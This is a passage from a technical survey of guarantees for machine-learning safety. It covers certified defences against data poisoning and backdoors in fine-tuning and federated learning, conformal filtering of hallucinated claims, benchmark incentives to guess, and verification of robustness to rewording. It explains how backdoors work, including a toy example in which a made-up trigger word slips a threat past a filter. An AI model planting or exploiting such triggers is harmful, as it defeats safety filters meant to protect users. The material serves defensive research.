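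The ensemble also helped against a real attack that poisoned a tenth of the preference data, far more than the certificate covers. The attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model and less than 6% against the ensemble.

These certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. If someone had already poisoned the base model, all 500 copies would inherit the backdoor and could vote unanimously for the output it triggers. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors as an open problem.

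### What differential privacy guarantees against poison

Differential privacy also limits poisoning, because it bounds how much one record can change the distribution of trained models. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) extends the bound to k poisoned records. If δ is zero, those records can make any outcome at most e^(kε) times as likely. Such outcomes include the model writing malware after a trigger, so the bound limits triggered behaviour for every possible trigger.

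This limit weakens quickly as the number of poisoned records grows. With ε = 0.1, ten poisoned records can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, but the limit for 250 records is about 72 billion times. Limiting 250 records to a tenfold increase would require an ε of about 0.009. With the Gboard model's ε of 4.7, one hostile phone could make a bad outcome up to 110 times as likely. A non-zero δ weakens the guarantee further.

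Ma and colleagues' attacks did less damage than the theorem allows, so private training may protect better in practice. However, *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) found that stronger privacy tightened the limit on an attack's overall effect but did not always strengthen the certified guarantees for individual predictions, because the extra noise it requires also makes the model less useful.

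### Averaging when some clients lie

In federated learning, a hostile client can send any numbers as its update. If four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for some parameter, a fifth can send −14 and pull the average down to −2. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no rule based on a weighted sum of the updates withstands even one such client.

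Robust averaging replaces the sum with a rule that is less sensitive to extreme values. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter separately, which is 1.0 here. Blanchard and colleagues introduced Krum, which selects one client's entire update. For n clients of which up to f are hostile, a slightly adapted version of Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f nearest neighbours and picks the update with the smallest total.

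Both rules need an honest majority. The original version of Krum needs slightly more than that, but the adapted version in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) works whenever f < n/2. Both rules also require the server to see individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

An honest majority is not enough if the honest clients disagree with each other. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that the squared distance between Krum's choice and the honest average is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates, where

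κ = 6 × (1 + f/(n − 2f))

With ten clients, two of them hostile, κ is 8, so Krum's choice can miss the honest average by 2.8 times the honest clients' typical spread. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example of how the median can fail. Three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two hostile ones send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, so the model moves in the wrong direction.

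The same paper notes that Krum's proof holds only if the spread of the honest gradients is small compared with the true gradient. This condition may not be met when the clients are hospitals with different patients. It also becomes harder to meet late in training, when the true gradient shrinks but the differences between clients remain.

### Small changes to the weights and large changes in behaviour

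Krum's guarantee and clipping every update to a fixed length both limit how far hostile clients can move the model's parameters in a round, but neither directly limits how the model behaves on inputs that contain a trigger.

Consider a toy filter that gives every word a weight, adds up the weights in a message, and blocks the message if the total is above zero. A 20-word threat scores 0.5, so the filter blocks it. Now compare two updates, both of length 1:

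- The first changes 10,000 weights by 0.01 each. The threat's score moves by at most 0.2, and the filter still blocks it.
- The second lowers the weight of one made-up word, "zorvex", from 0 to −1. Every ordinary message scores exactly what it did before, but the threat with "zorvex" added scores −0.5 and gets through.

Two weight updates of the same length can affect a model's behaviour differently. To limit behaviour, a proof must therefore bound both the length of the update and how strongly any input, including a trigger, can amplify a change in the weights.

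*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) adds noise to the weights during and after training. After each round, the server clips the combined model's weight vector to a maximum length ρ and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter. After the last round, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and uses their majority answer.

The proof has two steps. The first limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the noisy models with and without the attack. The second shows that an answer can't change if that divergence is at most

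−ln(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the noisy copies that choose the most common answer and the runner-up. If the shares are 70% and 10%, the limit is about 0.32.

For Gaussian noise, the divergence is the squared distance between the two sets of weights divided by 2σ². Keeping it below 0.32 for an update of length 1 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1.26 on every weight. In the toy filter, the noise added over 20 words has a standard deviation of 5.6, while the score is only 0.5, so only about 54% of the noisy copies would block the original threat, a majority far too small to certify. The method works better for a filter whose scores are usually far from zero.

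CRFL's theorem assumes that the hostile clients attack together in a single round and then behave honestly, and that the pattern they add to their data is limited in size. Honest rounds after the attack reduce the divergence, but usually by very little. If ρ is five times σ, each round multiplies the limit by 0.9999994. The theorem also requires a convex loss, meaning an error function with no suboptimal local minima where training could get stuck. Xie and colleagues tested it on logistic regression, a simple model that meets this condition, using handwritten characters and loan records. The theorem doesn't apply to language models because their loss is not convex.

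## Flagging hallucinations at a known error rate

A model trained on clean data by honest clients can still make things up. *Why language models hallucinate*, a 2025 preprint, describes asking a leading open-source model for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the preprint's authors, and telling it to respond only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

To specify a limit on hallucinations, a developer first needs a way to test whether a claim is true. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, count a claim as correct if a chosen reference implies it. The reference could be one Wikipedia page or everything Google can find. When they labelled claims themselves, they accepted factual and subjective ones and rejected false and unverifiable ones, so a true claim that nobody can confirm counts as a hallucination.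 Their guarantees hold relative to whichever test the developer picks, which serves as the oracle.

### Calibration, discrimination and a bounded error rate

Many models can state how confident they are in an answer. A model is calibrated if, for every level of confidence c,

Pr[answer is right | stated confidence is c] = c

The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts N answers into bins by stated confidence and computes

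ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence, of which 40 are right, and 50 with 60% confidence, of which 30 are right. The first bin is off by 0.1 and the second is exact, so the ECE is 0.05.

Discrimination is the ability to give true answers higher scores than false ones. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen true answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that some threshold separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than random scoring.

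A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that answers 1,000 questions, gets 600 right, and reports 60% confidence every time has an ECE of zero. Flagging answers below 70% confidence would flag all 1,000, including the 600 right ones, and lowering the threshold to 50% would flag none, missing all 400 errors. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) makes the same point with a weather forecaster who predicts the yearly average chance of rain every day.

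Poorly calibrated confidence scores can also identify errors. If the model assigned 52% confidence to every correct answer and 51% to every wrong one, its ECE would be 0.49, but a threshold between those two numbers would flag every error and nothing else.

Users usually care most about a bounded error rate, which limits how often false answers go unflagged. The limit can apply to all questions or only to the unflagged answers, and the difference is large. Suppose the operator of the "60%" model flags three quarters of its answers at random. Only 10% of all questions then produce an unflagged false answer, which meets a 10% limit of the kind given in the opening section's table. But 40% of the unflagged answers are still false, so the flags don't help the user tell which answers are true.

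### Where the scores come from

The probability that a model assigns to its own text is a poor guide to truth. It falls as the text gets longer, and the model may divide it among many wordings of the same fact. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, deals with the wording problem by grouping answers by meaning. The tester samples several answers to one question, puts those that mean the same thing together, and computes

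H = −Σ p_m × ln(p_m)

where p_m is the share of answers with meaning m. If ten samples all agree, H is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, H is 0.69, and if all ten differ, it is 2.3. The model that gave three different birthdays would have a high semantic entropy on that question.

Mohri and Hashimoto score individual claims in a related way, by sampling five more answers to the same prompt and counting how many contain the claim. Other researchers train a classifier on the model's internal activity, using statements labelled true or false.

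Scores based on agreement between samples can't detect an error that the model makes every time, and retrieved evidence helps only if it is correct. Koomullil (2026) notes in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* that a false claim passes both checks if it stays the same across samples and matches a corrupted source. None of these scores comes with an error rate, so the error rate of a guard that flags claims with weak evidence is unknown until someone calibrates its threshold.

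### Conformal factuality, step by step

Mohri and Hashimoto's method can turn any score into a filter with a known error rate. It is a form of conformal prediction, which sets a threshold on held-out examples so that the error rate on new, similar examples is bounded. Suppose the developer wants at most 10% of filtered answers to contain a false claim, and has 99 prompts for calibration:

1. The model answers all 99 prompts, which must come from the same source as the prompts it will receive in use.
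2. A language model splits each answer into separate claims.
3. A scoring function gives each claim a score.
4. People check each claim against the reference.
5. For each prompt, the developer finds the safe threshold, which is the lowest threshold at which every claim scoring above it is true.
6. The developer sorts the 99 safe thresholds and takes the 90th smallest as the cutoff.
7. When a new prompt arrives, the system removes every claim that doesn't score above the cutoff and merges the rest into an answer.

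The safe threshold is the highest score given to any false claim. Suppose a short biography makes four claims: that its subject is a journalist (score 0.9), has written several books (0.8), won a national prize (0.7) and teaches at a university (0.4). If only the claim about the prize is false, the safe threshold is 0.7. A filter that removes every claim scoring 0.7 or lower removes the false claim about the prize, but also the true claim about teaching.

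With n calibration prompts and an error rate of α, the cutoff is the safe threshold with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 99 prompts and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee is

Pr[every claim in the filtered answer is true] ≥ 1 − α

The new prompt also has a safe threshold, but it is unknown because nobody has checked the answer. If the 99 old prompts and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely, the new safe threshold is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being at or below the cutoff, which is the 90th smallest of the 99 old thresholds. When it is, every claim that survives is true.

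This argument requires no assumptions about the language model or the scores. Even random scores would give a valid guarantee, but the filter would have to remove most of the text. With n labelled calibration prompts, the target error rate α must be at least 1/(n + 1), so a rate of one in a thousand requires at least 999 prompts.

The 90% probability is an average over calibration sets as well as over new prompts. An unlucky set of 99 prompts gives a cutoff that is too low, and the success rate then stays below 90% for as long as the developer uses that cutoff. Across calibration sets of 99 prompts, the success rate has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Mohri and Hashimoto measured about 9 points when they calibrated on 25 prompts and tested on 25 others. A developer who wants 95% confidence that a particular cutoff fails at most 10% of the time can use the binomial calculation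 from the opening section. For 99 prompts, this means taking the 95th smallest threshold instead of the 90th.

The guarantee is also more secure for the list of claims than for the finished text. Mohri and Hashimoto use GPT-4 to merge the surviving claims into a paragraph, and they assume in their proof that it adds and drops nothing. They suggest showing the list next to the paragraph so that users can check for changes.

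They tested the filter on GPT-4, labelling its answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. Fewer than a third of the original biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised that share to about 80% and removed about half of the claims. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, for example, the filter removed a birth date, a birthplace and three award nominations, and kept the mention of his career at *The Globe and Mail*.

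### Accuracy on each topic

A filter can average 90% and still usually fail on one topic. For example, nine tenths of the questions to a medical assistant might concern common drugs and the rest rare ones. If 95% of the filtered answers about common drugs are entirely true but only 45% of those about rare drugs are, the overall figure is still 90%.

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, studied biographies that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote of 8,516 people. When the filter used a single cutoff for everyone, its error rate was higher for people whose Wikipedia pages had fewer views.

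The simplest remedy is to calibrate a separate cutoff for each topic, but this requires enough labelled prompts on every topic. Cherian and colleagues instead fit the cutoff by regression on features of the prompt, so one calculation covers overlapping groups, such as medical field and source of the question. Their guarantee then holds within every group included in the regression. In the biography test, the new filter kept more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones. It allowed up to three false claims per biography because the scores tracked the truth too poorly for a stricter rule to leave much text.

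Without further assumptions, no method can extend the guarantee to every individual prompt unless it removes practically everything. The developer therefore has to decide in advance which groups of prompts matter, and an unlisted group has no guarantee of its own.

### How much text survives

An answer counts as true even if the filter removes every claim, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that answers are useful. On medical questions, Cherian and colleagues found that a filter using Mohri and Hashimoto's agreement score kept 24% of claims on average at the 90% level. They raised this to 39% by learning the best combination of four scores.

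Their level-adaptive method lets the guarantee vary from answer to answer. It aims to keep at least 70% of the claims in each answer and reports a probability that everything kept is true. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required removing almost the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee left nearly all of it. The probabilities are calibrated within each listed group, so among answers given a probability between 70% and 80%, between 70% and 80% are entirely true.

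| Test | Filtered answers with no false claim | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto, biographies | About 80% | About half |
| Mohri and Hashimoto, search questions | About 93% | About three quarters |
| Mohri and Hashimoto, mathematics problems | About 90% | About 90% |
| Cherian and colleagues, medical, agreement score | 90% | 24% |
| Cherian and colleagues, medical, combined score | 90% | 39% |
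| Cherian and colleagues, medical, adaptive level | 50% to 85%, set for each answer | At least 70% in most answers |

The models, questions and labels all differ between the two papers. In the medical tests, GPT-3.5-Turbo judged whether a reference answer supported each claim, and a language model had written many of the reference answers. "True" in those rows therefore means that GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the claim to be supported, which is weaker evidence than a doctor's judgement.

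### Declining to answer

A short answer may contain nothing to trim, so the choice is between answering and saying "I don't know". An earlier approach, *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2024), samples answers until the collection probably contains an acceptable one, but the user still has to work out which one that is. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) has the model either give one answer or abstain.

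Their system samples several responses to a question and asks the model how many of them agree. It gives the response with the most matches, or abstains if the number of matches is below a threshold λ. To set λ, the developer runs the system on n questions with known answers and picks the lowest λ for which

(wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the system may answer at most nine of them wrongly. The expected share of new questions that receive a wrong answer is then at most 10%, provided the new questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions.

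In tests with Google's Gemini Pro, the method kept the error rate within the chosen limit. On questions with long answers, it abstained less often than methods based on the probability of the text, and on short trivia questions it did about as well.

The limit is on wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declined, so the error rate among the answers it gives can be much higher. A developer can bound the error rate among answers by fixing λ first and then applying the binomial bound to a new set of answered questions. If 10 of 200 answers are wrong, that rate is below about 8.3%, with 95% confidence.

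### When the questions or the model change

The proof of conformal factuality requires exchangeability, which can easily fail in deployment. If users start asking harder questions, the new safe thresholds tend to be higher than the old ones. If 30% of the new thresholds lie above the cutoff, 30% of the filtered answers contain a false claim, although the developer calibrated the filter for 10%.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested this on models that receive a reference text along with each question. They calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4, then applied it to the output of Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. The share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was significant on mathematics problems. Some scoring functions still seemed to meet the target, but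 they did so by discarding many true claims, and they behaved differently with other models.

In a harsher test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Accuracy fell sharply as the share rose. They then added false claims to the calibration data as well. With 25% in the test answers and only 10% in the calibration data, accuracy stayed far below the target. When the shares matched, the filter reached its target again but left many more answers empty. A developer who expects more false claims can therefore restore the guarantee by calibrating for them, but only by guessing their share correctly and losing a lot of text.

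Changing how the model runs can break the guarantee even if the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) reports experiments on eight small models and four datasets that varied the temperature and the quantization (the precision with which the weights are stored). Tests that used the same settings for calibration and deployment substantially overstated how reliable the system would be once the settings changed. An operator who switches to a compressed model should calibrate again.

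Some shifts are easier to handle. Cherian and colleagues' method can account for changes in the mix of questions if the developer specifies the possible changes beforehand. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) also adapts conformal prediction to new domains. Both approaches still require some knowledge of how the new questions will differ.

### Why calibrated base models make things up

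Kalai and Vempala proved that a model that has only been pre-trained must hallucinate at a certain rate if it is calibrated, even if its training data contains no errors. They call a model calibrated if the pieces of information it generates with a given probability appear in real text with that same probability on average. This definition does not involve the confidence the model states.

The proof uses an estimate from Alan Turing's work on sampling. Suppose half of the reports in the training data about what somebody had for lunch appear exactly once. Then about half of future lunch reports won't appear in that data. A calibrated model must generate unseen reports about as often as they occur in real text, so about half of its lunch reports will be new. But the model has no way to separate true unseen reports from false ones, and the false possibilities vastly outnumber the true ones,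 so nearly all of its new reports will be false.

In the simplest version of the theorem, with at least 99% probability over the training data,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

where n is the number of training examples, F the number of true facts of this kind and H the number of plausible falsehoods. If a million examples include 20% that appear once, and falsehoods outnumber facts a million to one, a perfectly calibrated model hallucinates at least 19% of the time on facts of this kind.

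The theorem needs assumptions about how facts are distributed. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a version with weaker assumptions gives no information once the training data is large enough compared with the number of unseen statements. The theorem also doesn't predict errors on facts that appear many times, such as capital cities, or on facts that follow from rules, such as sums. Models make such errors for other reasons.

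*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to models that receive prompts and whose training data includes examples of "I don't know". It also shows that the bound is nearly tight, because an efficient algorithm can produce a calibrated model that errs only slightly more often than the bound requires.

The theorem does not apply to a model that abstains, because abstaining gives up this kind of calibration. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, but it is badly miscalibrated because real text is full of answers. Abstaining takes no extra knowledge. Suppose a base model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. If it has to generate a date, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. A reported confidence of 1/365 in that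 date would be perfectly calibrated, and any sensible threshold would make the model abstain.

People involved in this research differ on whether hallucinations are inevitable. In Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, a November 2026 article, Vempala says that "hallucinations are inevitable because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 preprint, says they are not, because models can abstain when uncertain. The 2023 paper also warns against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Vempala's statement fits base models, while OpenAI's fits a finished product that is allowed to abstain.

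### Tests that reward guessing

Developers could train models to abstain more often, but most benchmarks penalise it. Kalai and colleagues reviewed popular benchmarks and found that the vast majority mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score (0.01) than abstaining (0). On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini because it answered almost every question. More than three quarters of its answers were wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors.

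Kalai and colleagues tested a simple remedy on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a question twice and judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer; otherwise it abstained. The percentages below follow from the scores they report with and without a penalty for errors.

| Model | Right / wrong / no answer, as usual | Right / wrong / no answer, with the consistency check |
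|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 |

The check cut GPT-5's errors by about two thirds but also removed some of its right answers. All four models have lower accuracy with the check, which gives developers a reason to leave it out when models are ranked by accuracy alone. Most of the remaining errors are ones where a model's answers were consistent, and this procedure doesn't bound how common such errors will be on other questions.

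Kalai and colleagues propose stating the marking scheme in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L, and abstaining scores 0, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 75% for L = 3. With the scheme stated, the consistency check improved every model's score at every penalty tested. When the scheme was stated but the check was not used, all four models answered too often at penalties of 3 and 9 and scored below zero, which is worse than never answering.

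This part of the work concerns incentives. A developer who marks errors more harshly than abstentions is free to train a model that abstains.

### Detecting hallucinations from true statements alone

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether a program could learn to recognise a hallucinating model. Their setting has a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. A detector receives true statements from the actual world one at a time, and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. After each true statement, it outputs a verdict on whether the model would ever produce a false statement. The detector succeeds if its verdict eventually becomes correct and stays correct.

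They prove that this is possible only for lists of worlds in which a learner could eventually identify the actual world from true statements alone. Dana Angluin's 1980 theorem shows that very few lists meet that condition.

A small example shows why detecting hallucinations is difficult. Suppose a machine may stop after any number of ticks or go on forever. Statement k says that it ticks at least k times, and the model asserts every statement. If the machine stops after five ticks, the model hallucinates, but if it never stops, every statement is true. An adversary shows the detector statement 1 over and over. The machine might have stopped after one tick, so the detector must eventually declare that the model hallucinates. The adversary then repeats statement 2 until the detector gives the same verdict, then statement 3, and so on. The detector eventually sees every statement, so the machine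 never stops and the model never hallucinated, yet the detector has wrongly declared that it did infinitely many times.

Labelled false statements make detection possible for every list of worlds. The detector waits for a statement labelled false that the model would produce. If one exists, it will eventually appear, but the theorem doesn't limit how long that takes.

Conformal methods already rely on such labels, since people mark the false claims in the calibration answers. Their goal is also more modest. Karbasi and colleagues require a verdict on everything a model could ever say, with no errors after some point, while a conformal filter handles one answer at a time and may fail on a tenth of them. Koomullil conjectures that no system can show its own confidence to be calibrated without labelled data from outside. If that is right, self-checking cannot replace human labels.

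Abstention is also compatible with this theorem. A model that never answers makes no false statements in any possible world, and neither does one that repeats only statements people have verified. Because a model can meet any limit on errors by never answering, a specification for flagging hallucinations should also set a minimum share of questions the system answers or of true claims it keeps.

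## Robustness to changes that keep the meaning

Stability under rewording doesn't imply accuracy, and it is worth having only in a model that is also accurate. A model that gives every question the same answer is stable, and so is one that recommends the same wrong dose however a nurse phrases the question.

### Stating the property

The opening section wrote the requirement as

for every x and every x′ in S(x): answer(x′) = answer(x)

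where the perturbation set S(x) contains the permitted rewordings of x. For a classifier that chooses between a few labels, only S remains to be defined. Free text also needs a test of whether two answers agree, because two good responses rarely match word for word:

for every x and every x′ in S(x): agree(answer(x′), answer(x)) = true

It can be hard to judge whether answers to two versions of a question agree. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, used language models to reword medical questions, for example turning "How long will I be contagious?" into "Will I be contagious for long?" Good answers might be "about five days" and "no", which are consistent, but a test that compares wording would report a failure.

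A model that samples its responses may give different answers when asked the same question twice in the same words. If its answers differ 10% of the time on identical wording, a 12% rate of disagreement between two wordings is mostly due to random sampling. Testers should therefore measure disagreement on identical wording first, or switch off random sampling.

### Which changes count

There are four common ways to define S(x). A synonym table lists the permitted replacements for each word. An edit-distance limit allows up to a fixed number of insertions, deletions and replacements, counted in characters or words. Models represent words and sentences as vectors (lists of numbers), and an embedding ball allows every vector within a distance ε of the original. Finally, S(x) can be a set of paraphrases generated by another language model.

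Each definition can admit a change that alters the meaning, and each allows a chain of small steps to end far from where it started:

| Definition of S(x) | A permitted change that alters the meaning | Permitted steps that end far away |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym table | "The biopsy was positive" → "The biopsy was good" | mild → moderate → considerable → severe |
| Edit distance | "I am now allergic to penicillin" → "I am not allergic to penicillin" | cold → cord → card → ward → warm |
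| Embedding ball | "good" → "bad" | A row of overlapping balls can link any two vectors |
| Paraphrasing model | A question about being human → a question about enjoying conversation | Repeated rewording, with a little drift each time |

The embedding example comes from *The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021). Many embeddings place words close together if they appear in similar contexts, as "good" and "bad" often do. The paraphrasing example comes from Casadio and colleagues. A user wrote that they liked chatting to a human and asked "are you one?", which the Vicuna model reworded as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" A chatbot that must disclose that it is a machine should do so in reply to the original question, but the reworded question is no longer about whether the chatbot is human.

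These definitions also leave out many rewordings that keep the meaning. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska point out that replacing words one at a time can turn "the movie was good" into "the film was nice", but not into "an enjoyable thriller".

If the formula holds for every x, then x must get the same answer as its neighbour, that neighbour must get the same answer as its own neighbour, and so on. When neighbours are defined as texts one character apart, such a chain can connect any text to any other, so the only model that satisfies the formula is one that always gives the same answer. In practice, researchers fix a list of sentences and make a separate claim about the neighbours of each, so a certificate for one sentence doesn't extend to its neighbours' neighbours.

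Whether a change keeps the meaning also depends on the task. Casadio and colleagues treated negation as harmless in questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, because a chatbot asked "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" should still disclose that it is one. They didn't negate the medical questions, since "pain when straightening knee" and "no pain when straightening knee" describe different patients.

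La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose a definition that also covers changes that should alter the answer. A linguistic rule generates new sentences from a given one, for example by negating it, and an ideal judge supplies the correct label for each. The model is robust to the rule if its average performance on the new sentences is at most a small amount τ below its usual performance. This would detect a classifier that ignores "not". However, the definition only limits the average drop, so a robust model may still fail on some of the sentences. People or hand-written templates also have to replace the ideal judge.

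### Regions that contain hardly any sentences

Embedding balls suit existing verification tools, which researchers built mainly for images. Any small change to an image's pixels gives another image, but La Malfa and Kwiatkowska note that almost all the vectors in an embedding region correspond to no word. A verifier may therefore reject a safe model because of a vector that no text could produce, or prove that a model is stable over a region that contains no text other than the original sentence.

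Casadio and colleagues measured how often the second problem occurs. They used one set of questions asking whether the user is talking to a robot and one set of medical questions. They turned each question into a vector with a transformer, Sentence-BERT, reduced the vector to 30 numbers, and classified it with a small network. They drew regions around the training questions, tried to prove that the classifier gave the same label throughout each region, and counted how many automatically reworded questions fell inside any region.

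| Region around each question | Robot: regions proved | Robot: rewordings inside | Medical: regions proved | Medical: rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each number may change by 0.005 | 88.7% | 1.95% | 97.9% | 0.09% |
| Each number may change by 0.05 | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Smallest box around some of its rewordings | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |

The smallest regions were easy to verify but nearly useless, containing only 10 of the 11,209 rewordings in the medical set. Boxes fitted to actual rewordings did better than cubes of similar volume. Marabou, a slower but complete verifier, raised the share of boxes proved to 11.7% for the robot questions and 61.6% for the medical ones. The "inside" columns include regions the verifier did not prove, so the share of rewordings with a guarantee is lower than the table shows.

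These proofs cover only the small classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not Sentence-BERT, which produces the vectors. If Sentence-BERT places the sentence about enjoying conversation inside a verified box, the classifier is guaranteed to mislabel it. An operator can check whether a new question has a guarantee by computing its vector and seeing whether the vector is in a verified box.

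### Pushing intervals through a network

Suppose a sentence has ten words and a synonym table gives five options for each, including the original. The sentence then has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 variants, and testing them all at 100 per second would take about 27 hours. A 20-word sentence with five options per word has about 95 trillion variants.

Interval bound propagation checks all 9.8 million variants at once. For each number in a word's vector, the verifier records the smallest and largest values among the five options for that word. It then passes these intervals through the network to compute lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value. If the lower bound on the correct label's score is above the upper bound on every other label's score, none of the variants can change the answer.

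Interval arithmetic is sound, but its intervals can be much too wide. Suppose a neuron computes y = 2a − b, where a and b both lie in [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 2 × 0 − 1 = −1 and an upper bound of 2 × 1 − 0 = 2, so the interval is [−1, 2]. But if a and b are copies of the same number, y equals a, and its true range is [0, 1]. The interval is too wide because the method doesn't account for the connection between a and b. This error can grow from layer to layer, leaving the verifier unable to prove some true properties.

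One remedy is to split the range into pieces. With a and b both in [0, 0.5], the interval for y is [−0.5, 1], and with both in [0.5, 1] it is [0, 1.5]. Together they give [−0.5, 1.5], a tighter range than before. Four pieces give [−0.25, 1.25]. This works well for one number, but halving the range of each of 30 numbers creates more than a billion boxes. Modern verifiers use carefully chosen splits, but the worst case is still exponential. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that exact verification is NP-complete even for networks built from ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

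Another remedy is to keep a formula instead of an interval. If the verifier records that a and b both equal the input x, it can compute y = 2x − x = x and get the exact range. Linear bound propagation, the basis of the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, uses this idea. The verifier still loses some precision at every nonlinear step. For a ReLU whose input ranges from −1 to 1, the best straight line that never falls below the function is (x + 1)/2, which equals 0.5 at x = 0, where the true output is 0.

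Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify because their attention layers multiply two changing numbers. Suppose q and k both lie in [0, 1]. Their product never exceeds either number, so q or k can serve as a linear upper limit. At q = 1 and k = 0, the first limit gives 1 and the second gives the exact answer, 0. At q = 0 and k = 1, the first limit is exact and the second gives 1. Shi and colleagues' 2020 method for transformers always used the first kind of limit. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, use a mixture, (1 − α)q + αk, and search for the α that gives the tightest final result. Every mixture is sound because a weighted average of two upper limits is also an upper limit.

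In tests on sentiment classifiers with one altered word, Liu and colleagues verified a radius up to 3.6 times as large as Shi's method did, with the greatest gain in the deepest models. Their search did worse than Shi's method in only one of 1,400 tasks. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, also combine earlier linear bounds and report that the advantage grows with depth.

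For word substitutions, researchers usually train the classifier to be easier to certify. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) limits how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. The classifier's certified robust accuracy on IMDB film reviews (the share it labels correctly with a certificate) was 84.3%, about 16.7% better than interval bound propagation. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also limit how quickly that sensitivity changes, and report improvements of up to 23.4% over earlier methods. Film reviews are a favourable case because they usually contain several words that point to the same verdict.

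### How large the verified networks are

The networks in this research are tiny compared with chatbots. The table lists some text models from individual papers and some networks from the 2026 verification competition.

| Network | Approximate parameters | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier, 2026 competition | 4,000 | A 30-number sentence vector |
| Vision transformers for image classification, 2026 competition | 68,000 to 76,000 | Every colour value in an image, by 1/255 |
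| Shi and colleagues' text transformers, 2020 | 1 million | Word vectors |
| Liu and colleagues' six-layer text transformer, 2026 | 9 million, plus word vectors | One word's vector |
| Image classifier VGG-16, 2026 competition | 138 million | From one pixel to the whole image |

The figure of 9 million parameters follows from the layer sizes that Liu and colleagues report. An eight-billion-parameter chatbot is nearly a thousand times larger. It also generates a response by running repeatedly on its own output, while these transformers run once and choose a label. Liu and colleagues describe the verification of transformers as "at a very early stage".

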